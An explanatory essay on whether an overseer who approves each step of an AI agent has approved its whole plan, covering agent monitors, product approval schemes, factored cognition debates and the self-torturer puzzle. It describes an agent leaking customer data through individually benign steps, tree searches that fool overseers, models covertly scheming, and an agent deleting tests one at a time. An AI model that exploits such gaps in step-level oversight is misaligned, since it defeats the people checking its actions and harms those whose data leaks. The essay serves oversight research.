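# Whether approving each step of an AI agent's plan amounts to approving the whole plan

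## Steps, plans and what an overseer approves

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, editing files or sending messages, to complete a task. It repeatedly chooses an action, observes the result, and chooses the next one. Some actions, such as sending an email, have effects that nobody can undo, so developers generally let a person or a second AI system approve or refuse actions before the agent carries them out.

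A *step* is one action that the *overseer*, a person or AI system, could approve or refuse separately. The *plan* is the series of steps the agent intends to take, including what it will do if things don't go as expected. The *trajectory* is the series of actions it actually took and what it observed after each. A trajectory can exist without a plan, since many agents choose each action only after seeing the result of the last, and nobody has written down where the series leads.

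An overseer can give a *local verdict* on a single step or a *global verdict* on the whole plan. People who supervise agents step by step tend to infer that an overseer who approved every step also approved the plan. That inference depends on the *composition claim*, that if every part is acceptable, the whole is acceptable. Factored cognition, the approach of solving or judging a hard task through many small and mostly independent pieces of thinking, depends on a similar claim. The composition claim fails wherever there is a harmful *interaction effect*, a consequence that several steps have together and none of them has alone.

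An overseer who approves every step the agent took has approved a trajectory. The plan also includes branches the agent never needed, such as what it would have done if a file had been locked or a request had failed, and the overseer was never asked about those. Overseers can also approve a step by mistake or without reading it. The harder question is whether an overseer who judged every step correctly has approved the whole plan.

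### The customer-feedback leak

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), a paper on predicting when an agent's behaviour will become unsafe, opens with an invented example. A user tells an agent, "Summarize customer feedback and share it with the team." The agent searches the company's internal database for customer records, comes across personal details while reading customers' emails, and saves what it has gathered to a working file. It then uses an external email service to send the summary to the team, as the user asked, but the email also contains the raw customer data.

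The authors argue that a safety system that checked each action separately would probably approve all of them, although the sequence is a textbook data leak. They don't say whether the team's mailboxes are inside the company. In their account, the data leaves the company through the external service that carries the message.

They call the pattern "safety drift" and formally define it as a series of actions that violates a safety requirement even though each action is safe *given its immediate context*. But when they explain why step-by-step monitors miss it, they describe monitors that evaluate each action with no context. The two tests give different results for the leak.

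### Four meanings of approving a step

An overseer who lets a step through may be answering any of four questions. Each calls for different information.

| The step is acceptable... | The overseer's question | What the overseer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| taken alone | Is this action all right, whatever came before it? | The action: its tool, target and content |
| given what has been done | Is it all right now, after these earlier steps? | The trajectory so far, including what the agent read |
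| as part of a stated plan | Does it match a plan that I accept? | A written plan, detailed enough to compare |
| given what is likely to follow | Where is the agent probably heading if I allow this? | Some forecast of the later steps |

An overseer judging each step alone would approve the search, the reading and the saving, since employees do such things every day. Whether the overseer approves the sending depends on how much of it they can see. An overseer who learns only that the agent wants to email the team will allow it, and the data goes out. One who opens the message will find the customers' details and can see that they should not be there, even without knowing the earlier steps. Dhodapkar and Pishori write that "no single step was obviously malicious", and the word "obviously" matters, because anyone who reads the email can see the leak in that one step. A sequence in which every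 step still looked acceptable after full inspection would be a much harder case.

An overseer who judges each step in light of the earlier ones still approves the search, the reading and the saving, but refuses the sending. The overseer knows that the working file holds personal details, and so checks whether they went into the message. The history mainly helps the overseer know what to look for.

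There is some weak evidence on how much this helps. The same authors ran an agent through 40 simulated office and technical tasks and tested several monitors on 72 of the resulting runs, 38 of which they had labelled as violations. A language model that judged each action with no memory of earlier ones caught 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. When it also saw the three most recent actions, it caught 57.9% and wrongly flagged 47.1%. That is a difference of only two more violations caught and three more false alarms. Three actions are also a short history for runs that averaged 8.3 steps.

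The labels are a bigger problem. The paper mostly assigned them by rule, based on the tools the agent used and the sensitivity of the files it opened, and its method could not inspect the content of an email. An agent that removed the personal details and sent a clean summary would therefore get the same label as one that leaked everything, and a judge that correctly passed the clean email would be counted as missing a violation. The paper acknowledges that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks. It also means the comparison cannot settle whether an overseer with the full history would catch the leak in the example.

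The agent in the example never states a plan, so approval under a plan could apply only to the user's one-line request. If the agent had stated a plan to read the emails, write a summary without names and send that summary to the team, an overseer could reasonably have approved it, and would then have had grounds to refuse the sending because the message departs from the plan. If the plan had been to collect the feedback and email it to the team, a careful overseer might have asked what exactly the agent would email, and stopped the leak before the search began. A less careful overseer would have approved the plan, and every later step, including the leak, would have matched it. This meaning of approval can therefore stop the harm earliest or not at all, depending on how the agent words the plan and how closely the overseer reads it. Most such plans would also leave out what the agent will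 do if the emails contain personal details, which is the contingency that matters here.

An overseer can still forecast what is likely to follow and object when the agent proposes to read the emails, because an agent that has personal details and an email tool may well send those details.

Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor that works this way. It reduces the agent's history to three values: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn the combination into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. From 285 training runs the authors counted how often an agent at one level moved to each of the others on its next step, which gives a five-by-five table of probabilities, P. The chance that an agent now at level *i* will reach "violated" within *h* steps is then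 an entry in P multiplied by itself *h* times:

Pr(violated within *h* steps | level *i*) = [P^*h*]_(*i*, violated)

This works because an agent can never leave the "violated" level, so being there after *h* steps is the same as having reached it within those *h* steps. The authors fitted a separate table for each type of task.

Applied by hand to the customer-feedback case, with the search results treated as internal data and the customers' emails as sensitive, the rules put the agent at "safe" after the search and at "mild" once it reads the emails. The agent stays at "mild" when it saves the file, then moves directly to "violated" when it sends its email, because the rules count any irreversible network action by an agent that has accessed sensitive data as a violation. In communication tasks, an agent at "mild" had an 85.1% chance of a violation within five steps. The monitor scores each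 action before the agent performs it, so it would probably intervene when the agent tries to read the customers' emails, two steps before the agent would send its own.

Nobody can summarise feedback without reading it, so an overseer who refuses to let the agent read it stops the task along with the leak. The paper also lists milder interventions, such as putting a warning into the agent's context. Here, a reminder to leave personal details out of the email would work better than a refusal.

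Their headline result also deserves some caution. The monitor caught 94.7% of violations in the test runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones, far better than either language-model judge. But in the full set of 357 runs, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a labelled violation, against 6 of the 157 runs on system administration and debugging. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, whatever the agent did, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). Most of the monitor's success may come from detecting the type of task, with the individual steps adding little.

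### How agent products ask for approval

Commercial agents ask users to approve single actions, plans, or both. Claude Code, a programming agent, can do all three. According to Anthropic, its manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a plan, and in ordinary sessions it cannot edit the code until the user approves. The user then chooses between reviewing each edit and switching to auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead.

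The person's share of this work has shrunk during 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the default was still to ask about every file write and shell command when the company introduced auto mode in March. Auto mode has since become the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. Users can still approve an action that the classifier has blocked, but they have to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. The approval covers only that action unless they grant it as a standing permission.

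Which of the four questions an automated overseer can answer depends on what it can see. In the requests that Claude Code itself sends, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for file reads and searches. It receives no tool results, because Anthropic removes them so that hostile text in a file cannot manipulate the classifier directly. In a case like the customer-feedback one, the classifier would not see the searching or reading, and would have to recognise the raw records from the text of the email. By default, it blocks sensitive details in outgoing content unless the user authorised those details for that recipient.

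Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, instead draws a boundary around the user's workspace. Inside it, the agent reads files, makes edits and runs commands without asking. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it has to ask before editing files elsewhere or running commands that need the network. Users can send these requests to a reviewing agent instead of answering them themselves. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says this reviewer works from the exact request and a compact transcript, which typically includes relevant tool outputs. The reviewer could therefore see the customers' emails when it judges the message, provided the transcript kept them.

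Agents in office products tend to ask for approval before they change something. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an optional setting under which the agent reads freely from connected apps but asks before making changes. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* says the company's Work agent stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. Under either arrangement, the person overseeing the customer-feedback task does not have to approve the search or the reading. The important request is the one to send, and the person may receive it without having seen any of the earlier steps.

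Developers can also restrict the action itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* gives the example of letting an agent email only addresses at one domain. This would stop some leaks, but not a message to the team that contains too much information.

Anthropic's browser agent has used both plan approval and step-by-step approval. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, users of the older side panel approve a plan that lists the websites the agent will visit and the approach it will follow. The agent then acts independently within that plan but still asks before sensitive actions, such as downloading a file. The newer panel shows no plan, and in manual mode the agent asks before each action. Notion offers plan approval as an option and recommends it for edits to several pages and for ambiguous requests.

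UT Austin's lecture slides on building such systems, *Authorization you build*, are much stricter: an approval covers one exact effect in one exact state of the world, never a goal. The slides list as a common misunderstanding the idea that approving a goal approves any reasonable way of reaching it. The person approves a record of the operation, its targets, its timing and a fingerprint of its content. In the sample code, the approval expires after fifteen minutes and works only once, and the program checks again just before acting that nothing has changed. If the customer-feedback agent had worked under this rule, approval of "email the summary to the team" would not have covered the email it drafted. The user would have had to approve that text for those recipients, and might have noticed the customers' details in it. But each such approval judges only one action, so a user who approves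 every consequential action has still not judged the plan.

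## The case for judging a task by its parts

Researchers who want to supervise AI systems on work too hard for any one person to check have made a serious case for the claim that approving each step amounts to approving the whole plan. If nobody can reliably judge the whole directly, that judgment has to be built from judgments of the parts, and their argument is about when this works.

### A tree of assistants

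Ought, a non-profit research organisation, spent several years on the question. Its *Factored Cognition* introduces the question with a thought experiment. A person with a computer and 15 minutes can answer many questions, but probably not one about a field of physics they have never heard of. Suppose that in that time they could hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that its answer arrives at once. Each copy can then use 100 copies of its own, and so on. One layer of copies makes 101 workers, two make 10,101, and three make 1,010,101. Those million workers think for about 250,000 hours in total, although none works for more than 15 minutes.

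Ought wants the contributions to be "mostly context-free" and to come from workers "who don't know the big picture", partly because it knew of no other concrete way to turn human deliberation into data that a machine-learning system could learn from. The other reason is oversight. Ought's *Factored Cognition* tutorial contrasts systems that people supervise at each step of reasoning with systems that people supervise only on final results, and it treats dividing work into small tasks as a precondition for supervising each step.

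Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought described the set-up in a series of talks in spring 2018. Each worker receives a question, a scratchpad and a budget, and can reply, take notes or ask subquestions, which go to other workers. Workers exchange only questions and answers. To multiply two large numbers, a worker asks others for a few smaller products and adds them up. A worker can also ask how to approach a problem, then ask someone else to carry out that approach.

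Any bad outcome from such a system would have to result from a series of reasoning steps that people had endorsed. Stuhlmüller thought this "far from a guarantee that the resulting behavior is good", but a much better starting point than supervising results alone. His position is much weaker than the claim that approving each step amounts to approving the whole plan.

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed turning the tree into a training method called iterated amplification. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start with a person, H, and an untrained model, X. H receives a question, thinks of a useful subquestion, and gets X's answer to it. After a fixed number of subquestions, H answers the original question. The researchers call the person and the copies of X working together Amplify^H(X), and they train X to predict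 the combined system's answers. The improved X then becomes H's assistant, which improves the combined system, so the answers X is trained to predict keep changing. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H picks subquestions and combines the replies.

At first X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone. X then learns to answer simple questions, which lets H handle slightly harder ones, and the process repeats. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H.

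Once trained, the model answers directly, without the tree of subproblems. Christiano and colleagues expect that it may learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole, because dividing an interesting problem and solving the pieces independently can be much less efficient. People would judge the parts only during training.

The experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Models trained with amplification learned them almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. Amplification needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the researchers replaced the person with a program that divided each problem in a fixed way. They acknowledge that the results therefore don't show whether people can divide interesting real tasks.

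### What the argument assumes

The argument for trusting an answer from such a tree is inductive. If the workers at the bottom answer correctly, and every worker who receives correct answers to their subquestions answers their own question correctly, then the answers at every level are correct, including the one at the top. The argument works only if hard tasks divide into small ones, people can reliably judge the small ones, and somebody can also judge how the answers are combined.

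How well a task divides depends on how well people already understand it. According to *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of how language models split up problems, divisions that people set in advance suit tasks with a known process. Its example is software development, which goes through design, coding, code completion, review and testing. But a division set in advance can't adapt to the particular case. A language model can divide the task instead, but then the overseer must also judge whether the model divided it sensibly.

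Small questions are usually easier than large ones, but some stay hard however finely they are divided. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give the example of deciding how relevant one experiment is to whether a new AI model is covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Experts can disagree about that, and dividing the question further may not help them. The researchers still think decomposition is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider how often that happens an open question.

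The argument depends mostly on the combining step. A worker who combines answers must have asked the right subquestions and must reason correctly from the answers. The induction relies on the unstated assumption that the list of subquestions is complete. In the customer-feedback case, the missing subquestion was what the message to the team would contain.

### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

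In March 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, set out his objections to Christiano's plan, and he later published them interspersed with Christiano's replies. The dispute was about alignment, roughly whether a system pursues what the people it works for want. Yudkowsky argued that a system built of aligned parts need not be aligned, and that concluding it is aligned requires a further assumption.

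Yudkowsky borrowed his illustration from the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a person who knows only English but produces sensible replies in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating pieces of paper. Searle concluded that no understanding of Chinese was present, since the person had none. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole could understand Chinese although the person inside doesn't. He reasoned that if a whole can have a property its parts lack, it can also lack one its parts have. If good people were trained to operate the elements of a computer by hand, their goodness wouldn't pass into the program. Letting them write a different symbol whenever they saw fit wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell what the program was for.

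Yudkowsky wrote that Christiano had once described the tree as people who each live for a single day and pass messages to one another, with nobody understanding the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". In his view, a worker's good values can govern only what that worker understands. He asked how workers who can learn algebra in a day, but not calculus, would invent an advanced method for training neural networks that depends on second derivatives. They might never do it. If they did, they would be following a procedure none of them understood, so none of them could tell whether the system was using the result for good or ill.

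Christiano answered that he had never relied on the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He wrote that misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures, meaning processes that search for or reward some outcome other than the intended one. So he would build weak systems that contain no such process, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without adding one, and repeat.

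The reply concedes that the composition claim is false as a general principle. Yudkowsky suggested that a large enough tree might end up searching for whatever output its workers would approve of most, and that such a search would find ways to fool them. Christiano agreed that aligned workers can carry out an unaligned search, and that this would put him "back to square one".

Christiano's position therefore requires that somebody can recognise a harmful optimisation process when it appears, and that harmless ways of combining workers are powerful enough to solve difficult problems. To meet the first requirement, he proposed an overseer more capable than the system it oversees, with some access to that system's reasoning, so that it can tell when the system has chosen an action in order to bring about a hidden bad consequence. He also wanted ways to find the situations in which a system would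 fail badly. He called both problems hard, and separate from amplification itself. He thought the real disagreement was about the second requirement, specifically how far cognitive work can be divided, and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would resolve it.

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, it is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. Similarly, an overseer who confirms that a step does what the agent says it's for has not ruled out other effects.

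Even if Christiano is right, his argument covers less than an overseer of agents needs. He was explaining how to avoid building a system that works towards the wrong end. He expected the imperfect systems in his scheme to make mistakes "all over the place", and aimed only to keep those mistakes from turning into misalignment. In the customer-feedback case, an agent could send out the raw records through carelessness, and the harm to the customers would be the same as if it had meant to leak them. An overseer who wants to infer that a plan is acceptable has to rule out such accidents too, and showing that nothing is optimising for a bad end doesn't rule them out.

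### Wentworth's bureaucracy

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth attacked the assumption that hard tasks divide well. He described his piece as an uncharitable rant that reflected his intuitions more than his considered view. He called the tree of assistants an infinite bureaucracy and asked why anyone would expect it to avoid the problems of real ones. Most bureaucrats, he wrote, are decent people who are trying to help, but their organisations go wrong because coordination and clean interfaces between people's work are scarce.

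His examples come from ordinary work. A business owner who also knows contract law will usually get a better contract than an owner and a lawyer who have to explain themselves to each other, and the same goes for a product designer who can code. He also pointed to an experiment in which Ought passed programming puzzles along a chain of people who each had a few minutes. One participant said it went badly. A commenter with experience of engineering teams added that ten people can design something none of them could design alone, but only if they constantly explain things to each other. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem is to change an algorithm, and nobody will see that if the laser expert knows nothing about the algorithm.

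One of Wentworth's arguments undermines Christiano's reply more than the others. A worker far down the tree might ignore its question and answer that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with a gripping argument attached. The worker above passes the message on if it's persuasive, whether or not it's true. With exponentially many workers, there will be many such messages, and the most persuasive will reach the top. The tree therefore selects for persuasiveness even if every worker is honest and well-meaning. This selection comes from combining the workers' answers, and Christiano's reply needed that step to add no harmful pressure.

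Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, doubted the analogy with real organisations because economists' explanations of why organisations are inefficient depend on people having different interests, and copies of one person would have the same interests. Wentworth replied that people with the same goal still struggle to work out who knows what and whose work helped. He had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who generally weren't trying to game anything.

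Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave other reasons for hope. The workers would be AI systems that try to do the task, without a bureaucrat's other motives. Designers could work out one elaborate protocol and use it for every copy, whereas a human organisation has to teach it to each employee. The system could also be far larger than any human institution. If each worker can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate a bureaucracy of 2^100 workers. Wentworth accepted the point about protocols, and said that if so much depended on them, researchers should already be testing them on people. The argument from size did not persuade him, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

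Ought's relay doesn't show whether Shah or Wentworth is right. Shah had predicted that it would go badly with such short turns, and thought half-hour turns might have worked much better. Wentworth granted that production lines and competitive markets divide work very successfully. But he claimed that solving alignment this way requires dividing a great many subproblems, and that a single one people can't divide is enough to make the approach fail.

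An agent's overseer has an easier job in one respect, because the agent has already divided the task into steps to judge. But the boundaries between those steps mostly follow the agent's tools. For example, sending an email counts as one step because the email program treats it as one operation. Nobody chose that boundary to separate safe actions from unsafe ones, and someone who wanted to judge the task by its parts might have divided it quite differently.

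### Insight that doesn't divide

*Intuition*, an essay from an online series on factored cognition, discusses an objection that Shah described on a podcast. The mathematician Ramanujan would hear a hard problem, see at once that the answer should be a continued fraction, and then ask himself which one. His reasoning seems to contain no small steps to delegate.

The essay first replies that intuition is not a special way of thinking. People catch balls without knowing how they predict where the ball will land, and they recall that eight times five is forty without noticing how they do it. In the essay's view, people call a result intuitive when they can't explain how they reached it, and all thinking consists of such hidden operations, or "primitives". Ramanujan had some unusually powerful ones. The essay admits that this makes matters worse for factored cognition, because people can break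 a problem down only as far as their own primitives. Acquiring new primitives usually takes long experience, perhaps thousands of hours, and no worker in the tree has that much time. The designers could start with an expert, but the tree could not add much to the expert's existing primitives.

The same writer later argued that the short working time causes a second difficulty. People find good questions by answering earlier ones. Suppose each answer adds a fixed fraction *c* to what a person already understands. After *t* questions their understanding has grown by a factor of

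(1 + *c*)^*t*

A worker with an hour might ask 30 questions and gain 10% from each, which would multiply their understanding by about 17. Someone with decades might ask a million questions and gain only 0.01% from each, which would multiply it by more than 10^43. These numbers are illustrative and real progress is much more uneven, but the model shows how a long, unbroken line of thought could reach answers that a tree of short ones can't. Workers can ask others which question to ask next, but finding the best question may be about as hard as solving the problem.

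This objection is stronger against *finding* answers by parts than against *checking* them. A mathematician may suddenly guess a theorem and later write a proof that others can follow line by line. Some agent plans can be checked the same way, and the objection has little force against them. But some judgments are themselves insights about the whole. In one of the essay's examples, a chess professional looks at an arrangement of pieces and senses how promising it is. An experienced administrator may feel uneasy about a list of planned commands in much the same way. If ten overseers each see only one command, none of them sees the combination that would have caused the unease.

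### Recent work on combining the parts

In 2025 and 2026, researchers shifted their attention from dividing tasks to combining the results. Bowkis and colleagues consider a future in which AI systems do much of the research into whether the next AI system is safe. Ten papers might each give some evidence that a new model isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective), and each might be correct within its stated uncertainty. The final assessment can still be badly wrong if the papers share a false assumption.

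Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a reviewer starts at even odds that a model is scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2^10 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption the papers share is false and they therefore show nothing. The reviewer would then be back at even odds in that 10% of cases, so the overall probability of scheming is about 5%, some fifty times higher.

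Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods of oversight by decomposition don't handle this satisfactorily, because they assume that the parts are easy to recombine. Reviewers could rely on a few key papers, which would make the connections easier to trace, but if an AI system picked the papers they would have to trust its choice. Safety engineers already use networks of conditional probabilities to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, and the researchers think such techniques may help. But a map can't include connections that nobody has noticed, and there will be many of those.

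*FormalJudge* (2026) describes a system that uses a program, rather than a person or a language model, to combine individual findings into a conclusion. A language model extracts facts from the record of what an agent did. An SMT solver, which works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then draws the conclusion. The researchers tested the system on records of agents behaving deceptively, using four sizes of the Qwen-2.5 model as judge and as agent, for 16 pairings. Ordinary language-model judges became less accurate as the agents grew larger. With the solver, even the smallest judge did well on the largest agent, far outperforming the best judge without it.

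This is encouraging if judges go wrong mainly in combining facts, but it helps less when the difficulty is knowing which facts matter together. A solver draws conclusions only from the rules it has, so if no rule connects reading customers' details with sending an email, it can approve the leak even when all its facts are correct. Strict logic also doesn't suit the ten papers, where the conclusion depends on weighing uncertain evidence.

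*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses the related problem that, for some tasks, no single expert can check all of the work. It draws on weakly supervised learning, in which a model learns from signals less informative than the correct answer to each example. It relies less on each partial judgment than amplification does, treating it as limited evidence about the work, so no expert has to vouch for the whole.

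### When the parts are actions

Nearly all of this concerns answering questions. Stuhlmüller chose question-answering because he thought it covers practically every other task, but he noted that his examples were all one-off problems. He still wanted to try tasks in which the world changes as the system acts on it.

An answer has no effect until somebody uses it, so a worker who receives a foolish one can ignore it, ask again, or ask someone else. If an agent has already emailed out customers' records, nobody can take them back. People can therefore judge the parts of an answer by trial and error, since whoever combines them can still leave out a bad one, but an overseer of irreversible actions has to judge each one correctly before the agent takes it.

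Amplification also relies on the parts being independent. Christiano and colleagues designed the model in their experiments so that the questions it handled together could not influence one another. But an agent's steps often influence one another, as when details from the customers' emails ended up in the message to the team.

Whether an action is acceptable also depends on the circumstances. One critic of amplification used the example of killing a pigeon, which is a small matter in a city with too many pigeons but a catastrophe if the bird is the last male of its species. A worker driving someone to a meeting needs to know which kind of pigeon is in the road before deciding whether to brake. Giving every worker all the relevant context would require each of them to understand the whole situation, which dividing the work was meant to avoid.

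In a tree of questions, a worker above each group of subquestions receives all the answers and has to answer the larger question. By contrast, when a user approves an agent's actions one after another, nobody has to use those approvals to judge the whole. The agent carries on, and the effects of its actions combine whether or not anyone has thought about how. An overseer could fill this gap by treating the step verdicts as evidence on a separate question, whether the agent should carry out the series as a whole. Amplification starts with that question and breaks it into smaller ones, but under step approval the user judges the steps in whatever order the agent reaches them and may never consider the whole.

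## Whether permission for each step is permission for all

Whether a user who approves each of an agent's actions has also permitted the whole series is partly a question of logic. The standard answer is that permission for each action doesn't necessarily amount to permission for all of them together.

### Why two permissions don't combine

Deontic logic is the logic of duty and permission. In its standard form, logicians consider every acceptable way that things could go. An action is obligatory if it happens in all of them, and permissible if it happens in at least one. Writing O for "it is obligatory that", two obligations combine:

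O*a* and O*b* together imply O(*a* and *b*)

Two steps, *a* and *b*, can each be permissible without being permissible together, because one acceptable course of events may include *a* and another *b* while none includes both. This differs from required steps, since if every acceptable course includes *a* and every one includes *b*, then every one includes both.

A dinner guest who came by car may drink the wine, and may drive home afterwards, but may not do both. On an acceptable evening the guest either drinks and takes a taxi, or sticks to water and drives. No acceptable evening contains both the wine and the driving. If instead the guest has to thank the host and has to be home by midnight, the guest has to do both. (Some logicians restrict the rule for obligations, because they think a person can have two genuine duties that conflict. That doesn't help with permissions.)

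An overseer who approves a command permits the agent to run it but doesn't require it to. Suppose an agent that handles invoices may pay a bill by card and may pay it by bank transfer. If it asks about the two payments separately, an overseer who judges each request alone can correctly approve both, and the supplier gets the money twice. If the user had instead ordered each payment, and the agent really had to make each one, it would have had to make both. The overseer can infer from a correct approval only that the task could go acceptably with that step in it.

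### Approving each step given what has been done

The natural fix is to judge each step in light of what the agent has already done, which is one of the four meanings of approval set out earlier. Then the guest who has drunk the wine may not drive, and an overseer who can see the card payment will refuse the transfer.

Approving each step amounts to approving the whole plan, however many steps there are, if the overseer checks every step against a fixed list of all the acceptable courses of action from beginning to end. The overseer approves a step only if some course on the list begins with everything the agent has done so far, followed by this step. After the last step, the only course that still matches is the one the agent followed, so that course must be on the list.

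But the overseer can do this only after judging complete courses of action. The guest may drink the wine because an evening with wine and a taxi is acceptable, which is a judgment about the whole evening. Overseers of agents rarely have a list of acceptable courses. They tend to ask whether a proposed change is worth making, given how things stand. A puzzle from the theory of rational choice suggests that this can go wrong even for an overseer who knows the whole history.

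### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a person who agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through the body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1000, in steps so small that the wearer can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may try out any settings he likes, after which the dial goes back to where it was. He then either stays put or accepts $10,000 to move up one setting. He can never go back down.

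At every setting, he prefers the next one, because it feels the same and makes him $10,000 richer. If he always acts on that preference, he reaches setting 1000 after a little over 19 years, with $10 million and in so much pain that he would gladly return all the money to switch the device off. He is then worse off than when he started, even though he had good reason to prefer each of the thousand steps.

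He has all the relevant information. He remembers every earlier step, knows that the offers will continue, and can feel how bad the higher settings are in his weekly experiments. An overseer who had complete records, but was asked at each advance only whether that one was worth $10,000, would approve all of them.

An agent's overseer could end up in the same position. Suppose a programming agent proposes to speed up a company's automatic tests by deleting the slowest one, and then repeatedly proposes the same thing. Each deletion saves a few minutes on every run and barely changes the chance that a fault gets through. The overseer can see all the earlier deletions in the log, but they don't make the next one look much worse, and eventually hardly any tests are left.

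The puzzle doesn't depend on changes too small to feel. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, give a version about smoking. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of setting off a cancer. A smoker who thinks the pleasure of one cigarette is worth that chance faces the same choice each time, however many came before. Yet the same smoker may think that no amount of such pleasure is worth the near-certainty of cancer that, on this assumption, comes with heavy smoking.

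They also describe an amnesiac self-torturer, who at every stage has forgotten the earlier ones and has no reason to expect any more. He makes the same choices and suffers the same agony as the man who remembers, but only the man who remembers seems irrational. So knowing about the series matters, even though it doesn't change what the next setting is worth. An overseer who sees only single steps is in the amnesiac's position, while one who sees the full log can do better, but only by considering the series as a whole.

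### Is one of the thousand steps a mistake?

Philosophers disagree about whether each of the self-torturer's choices is right when judged on its own. If any choice is wrong, the puzzle is not a counterexample to the composition claim, because an overseer who judged every step correctly would have refused that choice.

Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, compares the self-torturer puzzle to the ancient paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand can't always leave a heap, since otherwise five grains would be a heap. The principle must fail somewhere, although it is either indeterminate where or impossible to know. Elson thinks the same is true of the claim that every advance in the puzzle is worth the money.

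To show how, he builds an artificially precise version in which each setting adds 5 units of value in money, and the pain at setting *n* subtracts about 1.333^*n* in total. The self-torturer gains about 0.6 units by moving from 9 to 10 and loses about 0.9 by moving from 10 to 11. He should stop at 10, and an overseer who judged each increment correctly would stop him there. In real cases the values are blurry, so people can't see where the bad trades begin.

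Tenenbaum and Raffman object to any answer of this kind. They imagine Barry, who has chronic back pain as bad as one of the dial's later settings. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, and they will never repeat the offer. Surely he may accept, however bad his back already is. But if Elson is right, at some level of pain such a trade is bad even when nothing follows it. A defender of Elson could answer that the blur also keeps Barry from recognizing the bad trade, which would explain why accepting always seems reasonable.

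Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that each advance can be fine while the whole series is irrational. Most human projects, they argue, are vague, because no single moment decides whether they succeed. Someone writing a book has to spend many afternoons on it, but can skip any one of them and still finish. Someone who skips them all has failed to take the means to their own end, though they didn't have to write on any particular afternoon. The self-torturer's vague project is to live a life fairly free of pain, and he fails at it over the whole series, though no single advance is a mistake. They call this "top-down irrationality".

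If they are right, a bad plan can pass even though an overseer with the full history judged every step correctly. An overseer who refuses only unacceptable steps would then have nothing to refuse. Their remedy is to permit stopping. The self-torturer may decline an offer that, considered on its own, would be better for him to accept, because his project requires declining some of the offers. By analogy, the overseer of the shrinking test suite could refuse the next deletion without finding anything wrong with it.

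It is hard to say when that permission applies. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, imagines an academic whose office is near a leaking nuclear plant. Writing her article is a vague project, and she could easily continue it at home. Typing in her office is the kind of act the project requires, but that would be an absurd reason to stay in the radiation. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that the permission has limits, but White thinks they say too little about where they lie.

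### Judging a step by a plan nobody made

Quinn's own solution was for the self-torturer to choose a sensible stopping point before he starts, say 300, and keep to it. When he reaches 300, the plan gives him a reason not to go on to 301 that he can't get from comparing the two settings alone. A user who has approved an agent's written plan to delete at most ten tests has the same kind of reason to refuse the eleventh deletion.

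White objects that the reply covers only people who have a plan. If someone expects to stop before the pain gets too bad, but never decides where, and ends up at 1000, they have broken no resolution but have still gone badly wrong. Many agents and their users have no plan either.

White therefore proposes that the self-torturer should choose as if he had planned. He may move to the next setting only if that move would have been a step in some plan he could reasonably have adopted at the outset. To identify such plans, White borrows a method from the philosopher Erik Carlson, in which the self-torturer compares each possible stopping point with every earlier one. Since neighbouring settings feel alike, he may have to compare settings spaced further apart, such as 0, 50 and 100, until he finds a clear difference. If 300 is better than all the earlier points in that series, and 350 is clearly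 worse than one of them, he should stop at 300.

An overseer could also use this method, for example by comparing the work after every fifty actions with its state at each earlier checkpoint. If they compared it only with its state before the latest action, they would miss gradual losses, just as the self-torturer can't feel the pain increase from one setting to the next.

White's rule compares the present setting with all the earlier ones, which is a much stronger test than comparing it only with the start. In Elson's precise version, the self-torturer should stop at 10, but he remains slightly better off than at the start until 15. An overseer who asked each time whether the agent had so far done more good than harm would allow five moves in a row that each made things worse.

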